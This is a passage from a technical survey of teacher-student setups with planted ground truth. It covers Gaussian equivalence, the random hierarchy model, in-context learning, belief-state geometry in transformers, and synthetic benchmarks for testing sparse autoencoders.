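The original equations of motion required the sums that reach the student's and teacher's hidden neurons to be jointly Gaussian. The pixels here are correlated and usually not Gaussian, but a student neuron adds up a very large number of weakly correlated pixels, so a version of the central limit theorem applies. Goldt and colleagues showed that the sums are still jointly Gaussian when $N$ and $D$ are both large, provided the student's weights don't line up too closely with the matrix $F$. They call this the Gaussian equivalence property.

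In these sums, each pixel behaves as if it were

$$x_i \simeq a + b\,u_i + s\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is independent Gaussian noise, $a = \langle f(u) \rangle$, $b = \langle u f(u) \rangle$ and $s^2 = \langle f(u)^2 \rangle - a^2 - b^2$. If $f$ keeps only the sign of $u$, then $a = 0$, $b^2 = 2/\pi \approx 0.64$ and $s^2 \approx 0.36$. The generator adds no noise, but about a third of each pixel's variance acts as noise because a weighted sum can't use it.

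When $a = 0$, the overlaps become

$$Q_{ik} = s^2\, \frac{w_i \cdot w_k}{N} + b^2\, \frac{S_i \cdot S_k}{D}, \qquad R_{im} = b\, \frac{S_i \cdot w^*_m}{D}, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{a=1}^{N} w_{ia} F_a ,$$

where $F_a$ is the row of $F$ that belongs to pixel $a$. The vector $S_i$ is student neuron $i$'s weight vector translated into the space of latent variables. Without this translation, one couldn't compare the student's weights with the teacher's, because they have different numbers of components. The equations of motion close again, but they are more complicated. Each overlap is now an average over a curve, with one value for each eigenvalue of the matrix $F^\top F/N$, and the equations track the whole curve.

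With 10,000 pixels, 100 latent variables and two hidden neurons in each network, the equations closely matched a single training run. The student passed through the familiar plateau and then specialised, which here means that the sum reaching a student neuron became strongly correlated with the sum reaching one teacher neuron.

The final error grows with $D/N$, the ratio of latent variables to pixels, because a student with fewer pixels per latent variable can average out less of the effective noise. With the sign function and CIFAR10's estimated ratio of 0.011, the noise left in a well-chosen weighted sum of the pixels would equal only about 0.7% of the sum's variance.

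Goldt and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in students trained on real images. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, students of different widths first reached about the same error as a student with one hidden neuron. The wider students then improved further, as they did in the model. This fits the theory's account of specialisation, but real images have no known teacher neurons to check it against.

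Another test used 100 networks trained on CIFAR10 from different starting weights, with a single pass through the data. There were some images that nearly all the networks classified correctly and others that nearly all of them misclassified. Independent Gaussian inputs labelled by a teacher produced no such easy and hard examples, but the hidden manifold model did. Inputs of the form $f(u)$ also produced them when the teacher computed the labels from the pixels instead of the latent variables, so this test supports the model's inputs more than its way of labelling them.

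### Predicting errors on real images

A single layer of mixing doesn't produce realistic images, so in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) replaced it with deep networks that turn random numbers into such images. They proved Gaussian equivalence for one-layer generators and conjectured that it holds for deep ones. The equations require the covariances of the generated pixels and latent variables, which the researchers estimated by sampling. One generator had about 6.3 million weights and was trained to imitate CIFAR10 images. The predicted error of a two-neuron student again agreed very well with a single run.

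Real photographs come without latent variables or a teacher. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) predicted the error on such data for ridge regression, which fits a linear function with a penalty on large weights. The student's earlier layers stay fixed and supply the features, and only the last layer learns. The predicted error depends on the variance of the labels, the covariances of the features, and the covariances between features and labels. The researchers estimated all three from the full data set, so they didn't have to choose a particular teacher.

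The predictions closely matched the measured errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including the location of a peak where the error rises before falling again as the training set grows. For Fashion-MNIST, the theory worked with features from several stages of a network's training. It became less accurate as the training set approached the size of the full data set, because in the theory a student with enough data can match its teacher exactly, while the error on real images stayed above zero.

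The same approach failed when Loureiro and colleagues measured the share of misclassified images instead of the squared error. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, it worked on artificial images generated by a network trained on CIFAR10 and labelled by another trained network, but failed on the real CIFAR10 photographs of animals and other objects.

### When means and covariances aren't enough

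Ridge regression is a special case because its squared error depends only on means and covariances, and the Gaussian replacement matches these by construction. Other measures of error depend on the whole distribution. For example, suppose a student correctly outputs $(z^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. This output has mean zero and variance one, and it is negative about 68% of the time. A calculation that replaced it with a Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance would give 50% instead.

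Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, showed that such errors can persist in arbitrarily large problems. They studied a network with random, fixed hidden weights, and let the numbers of hidden neurons and examples grow as the square of the input dimension. For single-index and multi-index targets, which depend on only a few directions in the input, the Gaussian replacement gives the wrong answer whenever the training loss or the test measure isn't a squared error. In their simulations, the replacement worked for a polynomial target with random coefficients, which spreads over many directions. To fix the failures, they keep the few important directions unchanged and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables. The resulting model can still be solved, and they proved that it gives the right errors for a large class of targets.

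The loss function alone can determine whether replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones still predicts the student's error. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, trained a linear student on a linear teacher with inputs whose values clustered around two points. With squared loss, the Gaussian replacement predicted the student's error even though the student's outputs weren't Gaussian. The prediction failed when they mixed some absolute error into the loss. Their theory, which rests partly on an unproved conjecture, describes the student's output for a new input as the sum of Gaussian noise and the input's projection onto the student's average weight vector. The output is therefore Gaussian only if that projection is Gaussian.

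*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) identifies two other sources of failure: data made up of very different groups, and labels that are strongly correlated with the structure of the data. Labels such as "animal" may well be correlated in this way. According to *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), earlier proofs about training cover only fixed features or narrow students trained on fresh examples. The paper extends a form of Gaussian equivalence to networks whose width grows with the size of the problem, and follows them during training.

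### Directions the data never explore

Structured inputs also limit how much of a teacher the student can recover. Tian's theorem, described earlier, guarantees matching neurons when the inputs fill a region of the whole input space. *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the theorem to inputs confined to a subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space.

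Under conditions similar to Tian's, each teacher neuron has at least one student neuron whose weight vector, projected onto the subspace, points in the same direction as the teacher neuron's. Nothing constrains the rest of that student neuron's weight vector, so training leaves it at its starting value, much as it did the weights for MNIST's corner pixels. Yang and colleagues call this partial specialisation.

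Suppose the teacher is the ReLU neuron $\max(0, x_1)$ and every training input has $x_2 = 0$. A student that computes $\max(0, x_1 + 5x_2)$ makes no errors on these inputs, although its weight vector is at 79° to the teacher's. For an input slightly off the line $x_2 = 0$, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.2$, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that such hidden differences cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network fail. Across several training methods, they found that students whose neurons correlated more strongly with the teacher's were more robust to these examples. This association is consistent with the conjecture, but it doesn't show that better matching caused the robustness.

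Partial specialisation also affects how researchers compare networks. The two neurons' activity is perfectly correlated on ordinary data, so researchers can detect the mismatch only by comparing weights or using inputs outside the subspace. When data lie close to a subspace but not exactly in it, they provide a weak signal about the remaining directions. Yang and colleagues' bound on the angle between student and teacher is then much looser in those directions, and in practice the angle often stayed large even after long training.

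### Data built from nested rules

The hidden manifold model turns latent variables into an input in a single step. Sentences and images have more levels. Letters form words, which form phrases, and edges form eyes, which form faces. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study this kind of structure.

The model generates an input from its class label through $L$ levels of rules. Each rule replaces one symbol with a string of $s$ symbols from the level below, and each symbol has $m$ alternative rules, which the experimenter draws at random when setting up the task. For example, class 1 might become either "d e" or "f d", and each "d" then becomes either "a b" or "c a". "a b" and "c a" are synonyms, because exchanging them never changes the class. In the basic model, no string can come from two different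 symbols, so each input has one class and one tree of hidden symbols.

A student could memorise all the inputs, but their number grows extremely quickly with the number of levels. It could instead learn which strings are synonyms, replace each string with its parent symbol, and repeat this at the next level. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, while networks with more layers than the hierarchy needed only about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. The table applies these formulas to a task with eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight rules per symbol and strings of two symbols.

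| Levels of rules | Symbols in each input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 280 trillion | 32,768 |

Depth isn't sufficient by itself. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed an impractical number of examples.

Deep networks can find the synonyms because synonyms have the same statistical relation to the class. If "a b" at the start of an input makes class 1 slightly more likely, so does its synonym "c a". The random choice of rules creates these correlations. Each extra level reduces the squared correlation by a factor of about $m$, so a student needs about $m$ times as many examples to detect it, which accounts for the factor $m^L$. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) note in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* that learning becomes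 virtually impossible for long inputs if the rules are carefully chosen to remove these correlations.

The experimenter knows the rules, so they can check whether a network uses synonyms internally. Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged the lowest-level synonyms in an input and measured how much the second layer's activations changed, relative to the change between two random inputs. This sensitivity dropped at the same number of training examples as the test error. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the hierarchy from inputs and class labels alone. Each layer learns a stand-in for the rules at one level.

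The basic model has a fixed tree, so a network never has to work out where one phrase ends and the next begins. Parley and colleagues removed this simplification by letting rules produce either two or three symbols. An input with $L$ levels can then have any length between $2^L$ and $3^L$, and the same stretch of symbols may have several possible origins. They derived an algorithm that infers the rules from correlations between the class and short strings, and used it to predict how many examples a student needs. The prediction held for both convolutional networks and transformers.

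Theorists can calculate how many examples these deep students need and the best possible answer, but no equations describe how the students' weights change during training. When the rules are known and the tree is fixed, the belief propagation algorithm gives the exact probability of every hidden symbol, even if part of the input is missing, as *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) explains. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) cite the random hierarchy model in a proposal for interpretability tools that track how features combine at different scales.

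### Attention by position or by meaning

Unlike the networks in most earlier sections, transformers contain attention layers. An attention layer receives one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every pair of tokens from their vectors. For each token, it then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs a weighted average of the vectors. The vectors usually encode each token's position as well as its meaning, so the scores can depend on either or both. For example, a layer might link each word to the one before it, or a pronoun to a noun wherever the noun appears.

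Cui and colleagues constructed a teacher that combines the two mechanisms in *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024). Its attention weights are

$$A^*(x) = (1 - \omega)\, A_{\text{meaning}}(x) + \omega\, A_{\text{position}},$$

where $A_{\text{meaning}}$ depends on the tokens, $A_{\text{position}}$ is a fixed table, and $\omega$ sets the balance between them. The student is a single attention layer whose query and key matrices, which determine the scores, are equal and have low rank. For long token vectors and a proportionally large training set, the researchers derived formulas for the student with the lowest training loss.

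That student's mechanism depends on the amount of data. Below a threshold number of examples, the best student attends by position. Above the threshold, it attends by meaning, and its error on new data drops noticeably. The threshold rises with $\omega$, because the part of the target that depends on meaning becomes harder to detect. With enough data, the attention layer outperforms a student that can use only positions.

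The result shows that the same architecture and teacher can favour different mechanisms depending on the size of the training set. It describes the lowest point of the training loss, so it doesn't by itself predict when gradient descent will move from one mechanism to the other.

Practical transformers have much larger query and key matrices. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, allowed these matrices to have full width. In an attention-indexed model, the label depends on the tokens through scores $x_i^\top S x_j$, where $S$ combines the query and key matrices. Several such layers can be stacked. The student therefore has to recover a whole matrix for each layer, rather than the few directions of a multi-index model.

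The researchers calculated the lowest error any student could reach, and found abrupt transitions as they varied the number of examples, the width of the matrices and the length of the sequence. They also designed a message-passing algorithm to match the theory and showed that gradient descent can reach the optimal error. The model therefore lacks the large gap between possible and practical learning that Aubin and colleagues found for some committee machines, at least where gradient descent succeeded.

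### A different teacher in every prompt

Language models can often learn a new task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers study this ability, called in-context learning, by drawing a new teacher for each prompt. The prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x$, and a hidden linear teacher $w^*$ produces the labels $y_i = w^* \cdot x_i$. The student is a transformer trained on many such prompts to predict the query's label. Because the teacher changes with each prompt, the student's weights have to encode a procedure for estimating a teacher from examples, rather than any one teacher.

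Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, found that a standard transformer trained this way did about as well as least squares, the usual method for fitting a linear function. Theorists have solved a simpler student with one layer of linear attention, which uses the scores directly instead of converting them into weights that add up to one. After training on inputs with independent components, it can compute

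$$\hat{y} = \gamma\, x \cdot \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \right).$$

Starting a linear model at zero and taking one gradient descent step of size $\gamma$ on the examples in the prompt gives the same formula. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and found that trained linear attention layers closely matched this gradient descent step.

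For Gaussian inputs of dimension $N$, the best step size is $\gamma = n/(n + N + 1)$. It leaves a fraction $(N+1)/(n+N+1)$ of the variance in the labels unexplained. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training with infinitely small steps reaches this solution from suitable starting weights. With 20 inputs, a single step falls far short of least squares:

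| Examples in the prompt | Unexplained by one gradient step | Unexplained by least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 50% |
| 20 | 51% | 0% |
| 40 | 34% | 0% |
| 200 | 10% | 0% |

A full transformer must therefore be doing more than one such step. Its accuracy isn't enough to identify which algorithm it uses, because many steps of gradient descent and a direct solution of the least-squares equations give almost the same predictions.

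The variety of teachers in training also matters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on limited sets of teachers. With few teachers, the transformer behaved as though it were choosing among the training teachers, and it did badly on new ones. Once the number of teachers passed a threshold, its predictions came close to those of ridge regression, and it could predict the outputs of new teachers. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues derived a similar transition exactly for linear attention.

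### Generators with hidden states

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and no separate teacher labels their text. Researchers can imitate this with a hidden Markov model, which generates a sequence by moving at random among hidden states and emitting a token at each step. The student receives only the tokens. Because the researchers know the generator, they can calculate the best prediction for any sequence and everything a perfect predictor needs to remember.

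Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. One of their generators, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, with each set labelled A, B and C here. At each step, the generator stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token with the same label as its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

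An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best the observer can do is to keep a belief, which is a list of three probabilities $p = (p_A, p_B, p_C)$. When a token $t$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$p'_j = \frac{E_{jt} \sum_i p_i M_{ij}}{\sum_k E_{kt} \sum_i p_i M_{ik}} .$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $E_{jt}$ is the probability that state $j$ emits token $t$.

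Suppose the observer starts with no information, so each state has probability $1/3$, and the first token is A. The belief becomes $(0.85, 0.075, 0.075)$. The generator may change state before the next token, so the belief becomes less certain, at $(0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138)$. If the next token is B, the observer multiplies these numbers by $0.075$, $0.85$ and $0.075$, then rescales the results to add up to one.

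| Tokens so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order, and the more recent token affects the belief more. Since the three probabilities add up to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Each point leads to three others, one for each possible next token. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

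Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal pattern before looking for it in a transformer. They trained the transformer only to predict the next token, then recorded its residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts the correct belief for each sequence as a weighted sum of its 64 activations plus a constant. When they plotted the probe's outputs, they saw the fractal, which was absent at the start of training and became sharper as training went on.

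The probe is too simple to have created the pattern itself, since it has 195 adjustable parameters and there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens. But the fractal could still reflect only the transformer's next-token predictions, because in Mess3 one can work out the belief from the next-token probabilities, which the transformer has to produce anyway.

A different generator separates the two possibilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose an observer knows that the first bit of a new group has just appeared. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the activations distinguished beliefs that led to the same next-token probabilities. The final layer didn't contain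 the full pattern in this case, so they had to combine activations from several layers to recover it. The transformer therefore carried information about later tokens that it didn't need for predicting the next one.

A linear probe shows that the activations contain the belief in a simple form, but not how the transformer computes it. The formula above can't be the whole explanation, because it updates the belief one token at a time, whereas an attention layer reads all the earlier tokens at once.

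Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined this difference in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*. They studied generators of the same family as Mess3 and worked out that a single attention layer could instead add up a separate contribution to the belief from each earlier token. In the example above, a token's effect is multiplied by 0.85 with each step, because the generator may have changed state, so a token five steps back should count about 44% as much as the latest one. They used this reasoning to predict the attention weights and the arrangement of activations in one-layer transformers, and the trained networks matched the predictions. In deeper transformers, later layers refined this approximate belief.

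Other follow-ups tested which generator a network represents when several could produce the same data. Some sequences can't be generated by any hidden Markov model with a finite number of states, but a small model can generate them if its internal quantities don't have to be ordinary probabilities. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained transformers and recurrent networks on such sequences. The activations of both kinds of network followed the geometry of the small model, so a researcher looking only for ordinary probabilities over hidden states would have looked for the wrong structure.

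Realistic data also combine many processes. Five generators with three states each have 243 joint states, so a belief over the joint states needs 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs need only ten numbers and lose no information if the generators are independent. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), by Shai and colleagues, tested which form transformers use. When the generators were independent, the transformers stored the separate beliefs in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. Early in training, they also favoured this arrangement when the generators weren't quite independent, even though separate beliefs made their predictions worse.

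In all these experiments the generator serves as the teacher, but it isn't a neural network, so it has no neurons or weights for a student to copy. The ground truth is the belief that a perfect predictor would hold after each sequence. Researchers can check whether a transformer represents that belief, but a transformer and a recurrent network can both represent it while computing it in different ways. Explaining the computation also requires a theory of the architecture, like the one Piotrowski and colleagues developed for a single attention layer.

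## Testing feature-finding methods on planted features

Shai and colleagues knew what to look for in their transformers' activations because they could calculate the correct belief for every sequence. Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary language model contains, so researchers test automatic feature-finding methods on artificial activations built from features they chose.

The experimenter picks a direction $d_i$ for each of $n$ features and produces many activation vectors of the form

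$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, d_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and is zero for most features in any one example. The method under test receives only the vectors $h$. The experimenter then measures how closely the directions it finds match the planted ones, usually by cosine similarity, and whether it reports each feature as active on the right examples.

The planted directions act as the teacher, but many of these tests have no trained student network to explain. In those tests, a formula generates the activations, and only the feature-finding method learns.

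### Superposition in a toy model

Features would be easy to find if each had its own neuron or its own perpendicular direction, but superposition rules this out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to superpose features when the features are sparse. Their network compresses $n$ features into $m < n$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

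$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each $x_i$ is a planted feature, which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, so $h$ has the same form as the sum above. The loss is the sum of the squared errors $(x_i - x'_i)^2$ over the features, with more important features weighted more heavily.

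The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. With $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, the stored number is $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the network outputs 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, it outputs 0.3 and 0. It makes mistakes only when both features are active, so if each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the average loss is $p^2/3$. The network could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second, for a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$.

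| How often each feature is active | Loss with both features stored | Loss with one feature stored |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 5% of the time | 0.0008 | 0.016 |

Sharing the dimension is better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. This requires the ReLU. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues found that when five features, each active 5% of the time, shared two dimensions, the network arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

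A trained network may also leave some features out. In the same toy model with equally important features, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which some features have vectors of zero or near-zero length. If a method fails to find a planted feature in a network with partial representation, the network may never have stored that feature. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity when they construct the activations directly instead of training a network to produce them.

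### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for separating superposed features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, called latents, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets many latents to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and researchers hope that it matches the direction of one true feature. The standard training loss has two parts:

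$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards sparsity. Neither measures whether the SAE has found the true features. An SAE trained this way finds them only if they give the best combination of accuracy and sparsity and training reaches that solution.

Newer SAEs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold that each latent must exceed. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from only the first part of its latent list, which encourages it to put common, general features first.

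### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity. In one setting, every feature had a 0.625% probability of being active. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, because features in language models seem to vary widely in frequency.

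| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

This failure was hard to detect from the reconstructions. The three unsuccessful types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations in the first setting and about 71% in the second (range 67–73% overall). In the first setting, only three of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction the BatchTopK SAE learned.

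Reconstruction is a weak test here because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space densely. For any given vector, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time choosing the best direction for the remainder, removes roughly 90%. A dictionary unrelated to the true features can therefore reconstruct activations well if the method for choosing directions from it is good enough.

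Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The limit is wrong for most inputs, since the actual number of active features varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the directions, so the other types failed because of how they were designed or trained.

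When the features had unequal frequencies, all four types found mainly the most common ones. In this setting, the most common 23% of features account for about 90% of all activity, so an SAE gains very little accuracy by learning the rest.

### When recovery is possible

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what a perfectly trained SAE would find. They analysed a simplified SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the columns of $W$ form pairs of opposites or regular polygons, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' networks, one optimal SAE uses exactly the true directions. Its latents are $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, which can still differ from the true feature values $x$.

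In one of their examples, the first feature has its own dimension, and the other two share a second dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the stored vector is $(0.5,\ 1.0 - 0.8) = (0.5,\ 0.2)$. The SAE's latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the vector perfectly. But the second feature, which is actually the strongest, now seems weaker than the first, and the third seems absent. No method could do better from this vector alone, because true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

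Cui and colleagues proved that these errors disappear as the features become extremely sparse, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product. Almost every input then contains at most one active feature, so features rarely interfere with each other. In that limit, the correct solution is the only optimal one if the SAE has as many latents as features. For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that several features share, and report that this made the learned features easier to interpret.

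The theory doesn't explain the failures in the sanity check. In Cui and colleagues' examples, the SAE has the right directions but the wrong values, whereas most of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had the wrong directions. The theory also describes only the lowest point of the loss, and training may stop elsewhere.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found evidence of this with nested features, where one feature is active only when another is. Suppose "dog" always comes with "animal", both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with the true directions needs two active latents and has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a single direction for "animal and dog" reconstructs the same vector with one latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Merging the two features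 therefore lowers the loss, and mathematicians have confirmed this for the exact optimum with two features.

Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on planted features of this kind, and none merged the features or recovered the full set. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true features, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so results may differ for the others.

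### A benchmark with correlated and nested features

Korznikov and colleagues' planted features were independent of one another, which real features surely aren't. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger generator with more structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 are active at a time, and a few are far more common than the rest. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of all the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal".

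The SAEs had only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each latent with a different planted feature and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. Another, the F1 score, measures how reliably a latent is active when its feature is present and inactive when it isn't.

Several patterns matched what researchers had already seen with SAEs on language models:

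- Matryoshka SAEs had the best features but reconstructed the activations poorly.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well.
- SAEs with more active latents missed fewer occurrences of a feature but raised more false alarms.
- No SAE detected features as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. The best SAE had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression.

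The benchmark also helped to explain why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other type but were poor at finding the planted features. These SAEs choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and look for the best match to what is left, as in the 20-step calculation above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the other types' reconstructions got worse, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but found the planted features less accurately. When directions overlap more, a flexible search has more ways to build a vector from the wrong ones. In a language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would see only the improved reconstruction.

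Results on planted features also depend on details of training and scoring. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again came closest to the planted directions, and Matryoshka came last. They kept the hyperparameters from their own experiment and used a different measure of recovery, so their ranking doesn't directly contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. But choosing an SAE type for a language model based on either ranking would be risky.

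### Testing the tests

On real activations, researchers can't calculate how many true features an SAE has found, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE can score well without learning features. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model but kept every decoder direction within 37° of its random starting point. The space has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction has almost no chance of starting that close to a given feature.

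| Score for BatchTopK SAEs | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs resemble the lazy students described earlier, which fit their teacher without aligning their neurons with the teacher's. Across several models, layers and types of restriction, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and detected concepts significantly better in 21. But the gaps on tasks other than reconstruction were often small, so a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's own features.

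TopK SAEs with frozen parts also did nearly as well as fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of their simple setup. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because it shows only that the scores can't be used to tell whether a TopK SAE has recovered a language model's features, so one may have.

Planted features allow a more direct check, because an experimenter can build a perfect SAE and see what score it gets on a test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) did this for tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection for language-model SAEs. The perfect SAE had 4,096 latents that pointed exactly along the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench and were active exactly when those features were. Chanin compared it with 35 trained SAEs.

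One of the tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, if all the doctors in its training data are men, it may rely on gender to recognise doctors. The test then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 latents, SAEs with better features tended to score worse.

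Another test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off latents damages the classifier for one category without affecting the others. At the standard setting, its scores were essentially uncorrelated with how well the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones. Sparse probing, which measures how well a concept can be detected from a few latents, did much better, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But in its easiest version, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, even though their mean correlation coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

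Chanin also ran tests on Gemma 2 2B, without planted features, and found that the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on when the tests switched off 500 latents. Because the two approaches agree, the failures are less likely to come from a quirk of the generator. Chanin couldn't use planted features to check automatic descriptions or fact editing, because planted features have no meanings to describe or facts to edit.

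### Replacement networks with a different mechanism

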